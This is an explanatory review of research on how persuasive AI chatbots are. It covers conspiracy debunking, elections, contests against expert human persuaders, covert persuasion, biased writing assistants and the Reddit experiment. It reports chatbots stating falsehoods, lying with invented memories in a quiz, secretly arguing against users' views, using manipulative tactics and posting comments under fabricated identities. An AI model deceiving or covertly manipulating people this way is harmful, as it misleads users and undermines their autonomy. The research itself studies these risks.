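The studies also looked at different kinds of belief. A conspiracy theory often rests on a few specific claims, which a good first message can answer. If someone says the flag on the Moon seemed to wave, for example, the message can explain that it had a rod along its top edge. Opinions on a policy usually rest on several considerations, some of which may come up only as people talk. A conversation could therefore add more to a first message about policy than to one about a conspiracy theory, although neither study tested this.

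Conversations also don't always have a clear lead over single messages on political questions, as *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found for controversial US issues. The advantage found in Britain had mostly disappeared a month later. *Just the Facts* took its final rating straight after the chat, so nobody knows whether the effect of one message lasts the two months found for the conversations in 2024.

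### Elections in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues used a similar approach to study voting in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025. In the US experiment, more than 2,300 people chatted for about six minutes with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

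404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the model supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and that the model supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional video adverts in the 2016 and 2020 elections. About a third of the US shift remained weeks later, according to Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*.

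The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 people. The Canadian models argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and the Polish ones for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The shifts were much larger, at around 10 points. One possible reason is that Americans had already heard years of argument about Trump, so a chatbot had less new information to give them.

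The chatbots persuaded people more with facts than with talk about the candidates' personalities. Lin and colleagues also tested versions of the chatbots in Canada and Poland that could not make factual claims, and Costello and colleagues report that this dramatically reduced their persuasiveness. That matches the no-facts result for conspiracy theories, even though the question of which candidate to support has no correct answer.

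The three sets of experiments agree, but they are not fully independent because they share researchers and methods. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also worked on the election study, and Rand and Lin both worked on the British policy study. All three sets used short chats with paid online participants who rated themselves immediately before and after. A study by a separate team using a different design would add more evidence than another of the same kind.

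### Does debunking carry over to other persuasion?

Debunking works across a wide range of conspiracy theories. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports that it works even on beliefs tied to an old and deep prejudice. In *Just the Facts*, even participants who called their theory very or extremely important to their worldview lowered their ratings by an average of 8 points in the versions with facts.

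However, a chatbot that argues against a false conspiracy theory has an unusual advantage because the evidence supports its case. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims checked in the 2024 study as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The election chatbots had instructions to be truthful but still made inaccurate claims, and they made more of them when supporting right-wing candidates. Vargiu and Nai, who discuss the election study in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, warn that political persuasion by AI could exploit gaps in what the models know.

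In these experiments, "facts" are claims that a chatbot presents as facts, and a listener usually can't check them during a six-minute chat. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes the election chatbots as equally persuasive whether their claims were true or false. The conspiracy experiments show that people respond to evidence, which is encouraging, but it also means that false evidence can persuade them.

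The benefit of tailoring may carry over less well from debunking to policy. Answering people's own reasons appears to be central to debunking, but giving the chatbot a person's views in advance added only 0.43 points on British policy issues. This could be because conspiracy believers cite such different evidence that a standard reply would miss most of it, whereas the arguments for and against a well-known policy are much the same for everyone.

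## AI against expert human persuaders

If facts account for most of a chatbot's persuasive effect, a well-prepared person should be able to supply them too. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven early studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no overall difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations). But results varied widely between studies, most of the models were versions of GPT-3 or GPT-4, and four of the seven studies tested single messages instead of conversations.

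Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared newer models with much more skilled people. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. The first three measured opinions on ten UK policy issues, and the fourth measured donations.

### The human persuaders

The weakest opponents were laypeople recruited online. The researchers also ran a separate four-round persuasion tournament to find talented amateurs, and invited the winners to take part. The elite debaters had competed at world championships. They chose their issues, researched them in advance and held about five practice conversations each, totalling around an hour and a half. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour. Experts could win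 bonuses of £1,000.

The AI was one of several leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was instructed to lead with information. The experiments followed the standard design, with a control group, and nobody told listeners whether their partner was human.

The table shows how many percentage points further the AI moved opinions than each group did.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | AI's lead |
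|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

Canvassers also moved opinions, by 6.9 points compared with the control group, but the AI's effect was about twice that. Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual who outperformed the AI, and estimated that persuaders within each group differed little in skill. But the debaters averaged only about 18 conversations each, too few to measure any one person's ability precisely.

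In the first two experiments, more listeners dropped out of conversations with human persuaders than with AI, but the AI was still more persuasive after the researchers accounted for this. The chat software may have been a bigger handicap for the human persuaders. They couldn't paste in prepared text, which kept them from using AI-written replies, and they couldn't start typing until the listener had answered.

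The AI followed instructions to use the strategy that had worked best in earlier research, while in 71% of the human conversations the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. A different choice of strategy would probably not have closed the gap, because those conversations were about as persuasive as the ones in which people led with information. This comparison is only a correlation, though, since persuaders picked their own approach and may have picked what suited them.

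### Coaching

In the second experiment, 43 elite debaters used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have written at key moments in their conversations. They also received feedback for the first time on how much they persuaded people.

Coaching the experts by showing them better answers after they had replied improved their performance by an estimated 1.0 point, which is not statistically significant, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. Their average message grew from 54 words to 59, but they took 110 seconds to reply instead of 95. The unrestricted AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second.

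### Slowing the AI down

The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace. Software delayed its replies by varying amounts that averaged 92 seconds. Length was harder to control, because models followed instructions about word counts only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length each day:

next target = (51 − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here 51 is the target average number of words per message, p is the share of conversations already collected, and M is the average message length so far. For example, if a model had completed a quarter of its conversations at an average of 63 words, the next target would be (51 − 15.75)/0.75 = 47 words. Writing 47 words per message in the remaining conversations would bring the overall average to 51. The actual overall average was 55 words.

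When the AI had to write about as little and as slowly as the coached debaters, it was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI. This brought it down to the same level as these experts.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the limits worked by reducing how much information the AI gave. Its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and people. But either could still have a modest advantage. In the analysis that left out the slowed AI, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 3.0 points in the AI's favour to 1.1 points in people's.

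Listeners' ratings showed a similar pattern. When the AI was slowed, ratings for argument strength and for how much people learned each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. Ratings for feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and for enjoyment by 6.4. But listeners rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human, so seeming human does not explain the unrestricted AI's advantage.

Extra claims seem to matter less once there are many of them. When the AI made 25 fewer claims, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim, compared with 0.30 in the earlier study of British policy issues. If the number of claims explained the whole drop, each doubling of that number would add about 2.6 points. The slowed AI also kept roughly 70% of its persuasive effect, even though its messages were less than a fifth as long.

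### Length, speed and time to think

The experiment changed the length and speed of the replies together, so it can't show which mattered. Long messages hold more claims, but they may also look more expert or thorough regardless of their content. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply may bore people or break their concentration. It also gives them time to think of objections, which they have less chance to do when nearly 300 words arrive at once.

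There is some evidence that the claims themselves matter. When the researchers analyzed claims and words together, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words was. But they did not randomly assign the number of claims in each conversation, and a listener who is interested and open to persuasion may ask questions that draw out more claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues also don't know why more claims would help. Each claim might add a little persuasion, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a given listener. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one, and that would be closer to an effect of tone.

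Testing these explanations would take two more versions of the AI, one that sends long replies slowly and one that sends short replies immediately. Costello and colleagues tested something close to the second version in their conspiracy experiment, and the chatbot with short replies worked at least as well as the standard one. But it wrote 588 words per conversation, while six messages from the slowed AI would total about 330.

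Accuracy seems to have little to do with how persuasive a conversation is. The number of accurate claims predicted 75% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 89% for the total number of claims. Listeners also seemed unable to spot errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05), and inaccurate claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less accurate, so listeners depended on the choice of model for accuracy they could not judge themselves.

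### Raising money

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI's advantage extended to actions, because giving people information about an issue had not produced more petition signatures in earlier experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

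Claude was instructed to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves. In previous work, this strategy had raised more money or prompted more action than general information. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude increased donations by 21.3 points of the £1 bonus, or about 21 pence per person, while the canvassers increased them by 6.6 points. Claude's effect was about three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 points. The difference of 14.7 points is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

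Most of Claude's advantage over the canvassers came from larger donations. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude, and those who gave donated an average of 12.9 percentage points more of their bonus.

This is better evidence than the fundraising experiment by Genç and colleagues, where the money was virtual and there was no neutral conversation for comparison. But it does not show what made Claude more effective. Listeners rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, including making a specific plan to give and understanding what a gift would achieve. They also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Because Claude was rated higher on every item, the ratings may mostly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also had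 no slowed version of Claude, so it is unclear whether the volume of information explains the donations, as it seems to explain the changes of opinion.

The canvassers knew the cause well, but their job usually involves talking to people rather than typing. The result is therefore better evidence about whether AI could replace fundraisers in online chats than about whether it could replace them on the doorstep.

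### Five to ten months later

Among the 2,782 people who rated their opinions again in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders', but this doesn't establish that persuasion by AI lasts longer. If the human persuaders had also kept 14%, their remaining effect would have been about 1.0 point, well within the interval of −1.1 to 1.9. The result is some evidence against the idea that the AI won only by overwhelming people. Opinions adopted without much thought tend to fade faster, so if that idea were right, the AI's effect would probably have disappeared sooner than the debaters' and canvassers', and it did not.

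In the donation study, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. This may not matter to a fundraiser, who already has the first donation. It matters much more to a political campaign, because a conversation in January may do little for a vote in November. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

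### A quiz with right and wrong answers

Repeated contact might also make people more resistant. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while a persuader argued for one of two answers to each question. The persuader had to argue for the wrong answer on about half of the questions, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the promoted answer.

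The first experiment had 1,242 participants and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of questions on which quiz takers chose the persuader's answer.

| Persuader's aim | Claude | Human persuaders | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either answer | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 |
| Correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right, compared with 82.4% when Claude argued for the correct answers and 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers, perhaps partly because people already knew many of the correct ones, which left less room for truthful persuasion to help.

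One quiz question was whether Charles Darwin made his scientific voyage on a ship called the Beagle, which he did. Claude told one quiz taker that the ship was HMS Endeavour and claimed to remember studying this in a history class. A human persuader told another that Darwin had sailed on the Terrier and that the ship was named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Claude's instructions had described the quiz as a role-play in which lying was acceptable.

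A second experiment tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. This experiment had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the people from the first experiment on the types of question that both had used. DeepSeek's overall lead of 3.2 points was not statistically significant, nor was its lead when it argued for correct answers. It was significantly better than people at promoting wrong answers, by 6.5 points.

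The models' advantage also shrank during the quiz. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, and its lead fell by roughly 1.0 point with each question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. DeepSeek started 7 points ahead and its lead fell by 0.8 points per question, so it was gone by the end. The human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the beginning.

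Most of the decline came when the models argued for wrong answers, which suggests that people had noticed them doing so. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for other quiz takers. Knowledge alone probably does not explain this gap. Knowledgeable people would resist Claude both before and after such an episode, but they would also resist human persuaders, and there was no gap for quiz takers who had resisted a human in the same way.

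Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that this kind of resistance depends on people learning the correct answers. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong on the earlier ones. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they later relied on the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the accurate one 38%.

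The difficulty of the questions probably explains why people in the two studies behaved differently. In the quiz, people knew enough to get 70% right on their own, so they could catch some of the lies. Jones and colleagues chose questions that students had answered correctly 47% of the time in a preliminary test, no better than guessing. Political arguments are more like these harder questions, because listeners rarely find out during a conversation whether a statistic was true. People therefore can't be counted on to grow resistant to an inaccurate political chatbot just by using it more.

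Jones and colleagues also found that when people received feedback, they relied more on AI advisers (83%) than on human ones (65%). Having been right before helped an AI adviser more than it helped a human one. A chatbot that earns trust by answering everyday questions correctly might therefore be more persuasive on subjects where the user can't check its answers, although this experiment tested only reasoning questions.

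### Does confident wording explain the advantage?

Liu and colleagues suggest that their models persuaded people partly by sounding more certain. They counted "maximisers", words that express the highest degree of something, such as "absolutely" and "completely". These made up a larger share of Claude's words than of human persuaders', and quiz takers were more likely to comply when their persuader used maximisers more often. In a statistical model with five features of the persuaders' language, only maximisers could significantly account for part of Claude's lead.

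Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of this in their contest. Their AI used fewer maximisers and fewer "boosters", such as "very" and "really", than the human persuaders did. It also used fewer hedges, such as "perhaps" and "probably", but adjusting for all three did not reduce its lead.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because maximisers explain only a small part of the quiz result. The calculation multiplies the difference in maximiser use between Claude and people by the link between maximisers and compliance:

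0.15 × 10.4 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

That is about a fifth of Claude's lead. Claude's extra 0.15 maximisers per 100 words amount to about one more word like "absolutely" over the quiz's ten conversations, which is unlikely to have changed many answers. More likely, maximisers go along with something else in Claude's writing that persuades people, a possibility that Liu and colleagues also raise. DeepSeek used maximisers even more often than Claude and was less persuasive.

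The same analysis suggests that the amount of text mattered more. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while people wrote 14. Word count accounted for an estimated 6.5 points of Claude's lead when tested alone and 4.8 points when the other features were included. Both estimates are imprecise, and the second is not statistically significant, but they are several times larger than the estimate for maximisers. The quiz therefore offers some support for the idea that AI persuades by saying more, even though Claude was instructed to be very concise.

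The word list is also a poor measure of confidence. Its eight entries are "absolutely", "completely", "entirely", "extremely", "fully", "perfectly", "totally" and "ultimately". In the published examples, Claude repeatedly tells quiz takers that an answer is "definitely" right, a word which is not on the list. DeepSeek's remark that something was "totally made up over time" counts, although "totally" describes the supposed myth and not how sure DeepSeek is. A long message full of figures can also sound authoritative without using any of these words.

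Confidence may still matter more in a quiz than in a political conversation. A quiz taker who doesn't know which painting Edvard Munch is famous for has a good reason to follow someone who sounds sure, but a listener with an opinion on a policy may want reasons before changing it. Chen and colleagues found that confident wording was also correlated with persuasion on ChangeMyView, where people argue about opinions. However, neither the quiz nor the contest with experts varied the wording at random.

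### Text, strangers and paid listeners

Typing puts people at a disadvantage. In the 95 seconds that an elite debater took to send 54 words, someone speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute could say nearly 240, almost as many as in the AI's average message. If AI leads because it gives more information, it could lose much of that lead in a spoken debate. Face-to-face persuaders can also use their voice, expression and reputation, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video persuaded only slightly better than text and attentive listening added nothing.

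AI can also persuade people aloud. Moore and colleagues had 24 people talk with a chatbot in audio clips of up to 30 seconds, and the chatbot changed their beliefs significantly more than a control conversation did. But participants could also read a transcript, and no human persuaders took part, so the study doesn't show whether AI or humans are more persuasive in speech.

The human persuaders in the contest were also strangers to their listeners. A debater had 14 minutes to earn the trust that a friend or family doctor starts with, so the AI may not outperform people the listener already trusts. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also do better than the groups tested.

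The participants had volunteered for paid online surveys and earned about £12 an hour. The AI's lead appeared in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, so it does not depend on one type of participant, but all the participants had agreed to have the conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. In these experiments, the researchers paid participants to listen to the debaters and canvassers as well as to the AI.

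## Covert persuasion in everyday use

In everyday use, nobody pays people to sit through an argument, so a chatbot set up to persuade them would have to wait until they raised the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this approach on 3,160 people, randomly divided into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a custom chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

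Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The covert effect may be indistinguishable from zero. If the groups were about equal in size and people's starting views explained half of the variation in their final ones, the standard error would be about 0.03. The true effect could then plausibly be between zero and almost 0.1, which is still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

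### Low exposure or weak arguments?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force their users into openly persuasive conversations. But a small average effect can arise in two ways. If the covert chatbot affected only people who raised the policy, then

average effect = share of people who raised it × average effect on those people

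If 10% of participants raised the policy, an average of 0.034 implies an effect of 0.34 on them, almost as large as that of the open conversation. If half of them did, the implied effect is 0.068, about a fifth of the open conversation's. If everyone did, covert arguments hardly worked. To tell which case is true, researchers would need to compare people who raised the policy with the covert chatbot to people who raised it with the ordinary one.

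Low exposure probably explains much of the result, since few people have much reason to discuss any one economic policy with a chatbot. The open conversation shows that views on this policy could change. Hiding the aim does not seem to make arguments weak, since the chatbots in the British policy experiments also hid their aim and still changed opinions.

A Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India also found that a chatbot with a hidden goal can influence people. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, participants either read information cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. When Gemini had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone, it still shifted some participants' beliefs. It used manipulative tactics in 8.8% of its responses, compared with 30.3% when told to manipulate.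 However, these participants were assigned to talk to Gemini, so their exposure was guaranteed.

The covert arguments may have been weaker as well as rarer, because an argument made while answering another question has less room for evidence than a conversation devoted to the policy. Their effect may also have had more time to fade. Someone who raised the policy in the second week could have forgotten the chatbot's argument by the eighth, whereas the open conversation came at the end.

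In the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants tended to rely heavily on AI advisers from the start, and relied on them less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. A chatbot may therefore have little extra trust to gain from eight weeks of useful answers, which gives some reason to doubt that those answers would make people easier to persuade.

### Biased writing help

AI writing assistants can expose people to bias in every sentence they write. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote about a social issue while an assistant suggested completions that favoured one side. The suggestions leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for convicts,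 according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*.

In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is equivalent to about 12 points out of 100, similar to the effect of a conversation with a strong AI persuader.

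Most participants did not notice the bias. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had also found this. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) quotes one of them, Mor Naaman, on how such writing feels: "I'm expressing my own thoughts with some aid." In the newer experiments, warning some people about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others about it afterwards.

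The assistant also changed attitudes more than similar material presented as ordinary text did. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* attributes this to people writing the biased views themselves, which can change what they believe. This is probably part of the reason, but Particle.news reports that attitudes shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text. A suggestion that appears mid-sentence may influence what someone thinks of next, even if they type something else.

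These results are compatible with the eight-week experiment because the two designs gave people very different amounts of exposure. Everyone in the writing experiments had to write about the chosen issue, saw suggestions as they typed, and took the survey after the task. In ordinary life, people would mostly use the same assistant for other writing, such as emails about meetings. The writing experiments show what biased help can do when someone is already working on the issue, but not how often that happens.

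The experiments also cast some doubt on the idea that AI persuades mainly by supplying information. An autocomplete suggestion has little room for evidence, so it probably influences people more by prompting them to express a view. But the suggestions varied in what they claimed, so the experiments do not show that tone was responsible.

Advertisers may find it easier than political campaigns to reach people at the right moment, since someone asking a chatbot what to buy has already raised the subject. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out that companies have growing financial reasons to build commercial influence into such conversations.

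### Ordinary answers

An audit of ChatGPT around the 2026 US midterm elections measured the political slant people may encounter even without a planned campaign. About a week after the vote, Princeton researchers had 167 people in five states with close Senate races install a browser extension that sent ChatGPT the same political questions from each person's own account. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user switched on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated the answers for partisan slant.

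*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that using ChatGPT's memory changed the political slant of its answers slightly more than asking the same question again did. Answers with memory leaned towards the user's own party by 0.08 standard deviations, which could be chance (p = 0.07). When people named a priority, such as childcare costs, and asked whom they should have voted for, ChatGPT picked a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, compared with 2 of 576 before the election.

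Such small differences seem unlikely to change many votes, although the researchers did not measure anyone's opinions. A lean towards the user's own party would also tend to confirm existing views, the opposite of what the covert chatbot did in the eight-week experiment.

Ordinary advice from a chatbot can affect what people do, even when the chatbot has no hidden aim. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had a random half of them discuss inflation and their finances with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged.

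Advice does not always have this effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Neither ChatGPT-5.5 nor a human adviser changed how much they chose to give. People may be more open to advice on how to manage a budget than on how generous to be, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

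### The Reddit experiment

In the best-known covert experiment, University of Zurich researchers posed as ordinary users and posted AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025. The people involved had not agreed to join a study. Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them.

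The system had three versions. A generic one used no personal profile. A personalised one used a language model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, based on their earlier posts. The third used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won a delta, the forum's mark for a change of view. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, had a language model compare them in a tournament, and published the winner after a random delay. The reward model in the British policy experiments chose replies in a similar way, but it used predictions based on measured changes of opinion instead of a language model's judgement.

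Many of the comments included invented life stories. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, background or experience. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which a language model does not have. One account wrote that it worked in tech and had met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. The comments expressed disagreement more openly and relied more on outside sources than replies written by people did.

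The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. People objected to the hidden automation, the false identities and the profiling without consent. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. The lead researcher received a formal warning.

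The team admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the social importance of the research justified doing so. It also said it had personalised replies using only broad demographic attributes. According to The Decoder, this claim did not fully match the team's preregistered plan, which included instructions for the AI to use personal information.

Public reports credited accounts with 6 to 12 deltas each, which posters award to comments that change their minds. The accounts posted an average of 46 comments, so if those totals were typical, about one comment in eight to one in four changed a poster's mind. That would be impressive, but the researchers withdrew their draft paper, and outsiders can't check its conclusions from the released comments. The comments aren't labeled with the version of the system that wrote them, so outsiders can't test whether the profiling helped.

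Delta counts alone also cannot show that AI was more persuasive than people would have been. That would require a comparison with human replies to similar posts, written around the same time. Some comments may have earned deltas because an invented experience made them believable, in which case their success would be due more to deception than to argument.

In the experiment, AI accounts took part in ChangeMyView, a debate forum, for four months, and some users said the accounts had changed their minds. But the forum is an unusually favourable place for covert persuasion. Its users post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it, so the accounts did not have to wait for a topic or compete for attention as most covert persuaders would.

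### Telling people about the aim

Telling users that a chatbot is an AI, as EU law now requires in many cases, may do little to protect them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had the same chatbot argue for one of 60 British policies and varied only what participants learned about it. They told everyone that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation.

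| What participants saw | Shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's persuasive instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no detectable difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants had little to learn from the label, because at least 98% of people in every group recognised that they had talked to an AI. Of those who had seen no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one.

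The fuller disclosure roughly halved the effect. The disclosure quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its instruction to hide its persuasive goal. The 95% interval for the reduction is 4.4 to 9.3 points, and the estimates had the same sign for all 60 policies.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain this through persuasion knowledge, the idea that people examine a message more critically when they recognise it as an attempt to influence them. The disclosure made people more aware of the attempt to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and they reported arguing against the chatbot more, by 0.49 points. They did not become noticeably angrier or leave sooner, and they sent slightly more optional messages than people who saw no label.

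That explanation is plausible, but participants answered these questions after giving their final opinion. Those who had not changed their minds might remember arguing more because of that. The experiment also cannot show which part of the disclosure mattered. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to hide its goal gives people a reason to distrust it beyond the attempt to persuade them. This may be why Costello and colleagues found no clear drop in persuasion when they told people only that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory.

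The disclosure may also have worked better than the warnings about biased writing help because it was more specific, naming the position in advance. The chatbot then presented arguments that people could answer, whereas a suggested phrase may not feel like an argument. But the experiments also differed in their tasks and populations, which could explain the contrast.

Arguing back is also central to *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026). In its experiments, participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise, with what they believed was either a person or an AI. A language model wrote all the replies. Participants argued less and were persuaded more when they thought they were talking to an AI. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

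If this holds more widely, pretending to be human could make a covert chatbot less persuasive, because people would resist more. But conspiracy believers changed their minds by similar amounts whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. People may defend a belief they care about against anyone, and may give up an argument about exercise more easily if they think the other side cannot be persuaded.

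All these protections depend on honest disclosure. Someone running a covert campaign has no reason to quote the chatbot's real instructions and could lie to users about its purpose. Even an accurate notice may lose its effect once people have seen it many times.

### Missing evidence, or hidden success?

If AI persuades as well as the experiments suggest, its effects on elections and public debate should perhaps be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026) looks for them in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and finds almost none. In the 2026 midterms, for example, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans did about 90% of that spending but lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points.

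This is weak evidence about chatbots. Most adverts are not conversations, and the spending could have won some votes even if other events lost more. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, so an error in one direction cannot show that a particular campaign method had no effect.

The figures for text messages are more relevant. Tadepalli cites a campaign, reported in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), in which only 1.7% of the voters contacted by a chatbot replied. If the chatbot had moved every one of those people by 10 points, about as much as in a typical experiment, the average shift among all the voters contacted would have been 0.17 points. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, so a few people may have had long conversations, but they were at most about one in 300 of the voters contacted.

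Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because volunteers have already agreed to give the AI their attention. Simon also sees attention as the main obstacle, and cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving of about a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign but far from revolutionary, because the campaign still has to pay to reach people, even though generating the conversation costs very little.

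The attention argument applies best to outsiders, such as campaigns and foreign governments. A company with a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, as would anyone who tampered with the chatbot's instructions. But users may not bring up the right subject, which was also the obstacle in the eight-week experiment.

One reply to Tadepalli's argument is that successful covert persuasion may leave no visible trace. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. But OpenAI could report only the operations it had found, and subtler ones may be harder to find. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* argues that even attempts that appear to fail can create doubt or influence vulnerable people whom tests leave out.

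Users may not notice influence, as the writing experiments showed, and they seldom challenge what chatbots tell them. Al Jadeed's *40 million messages* describes a Rutgers University study of 3.9 million conversations. People objected to answers in only 1.6% of the conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for supporting evidence in 0.22%. This suggests that user complaints would be a poor way to detect bias, although it doesn't show that people accept bias, since many of the answers may have been accurate.

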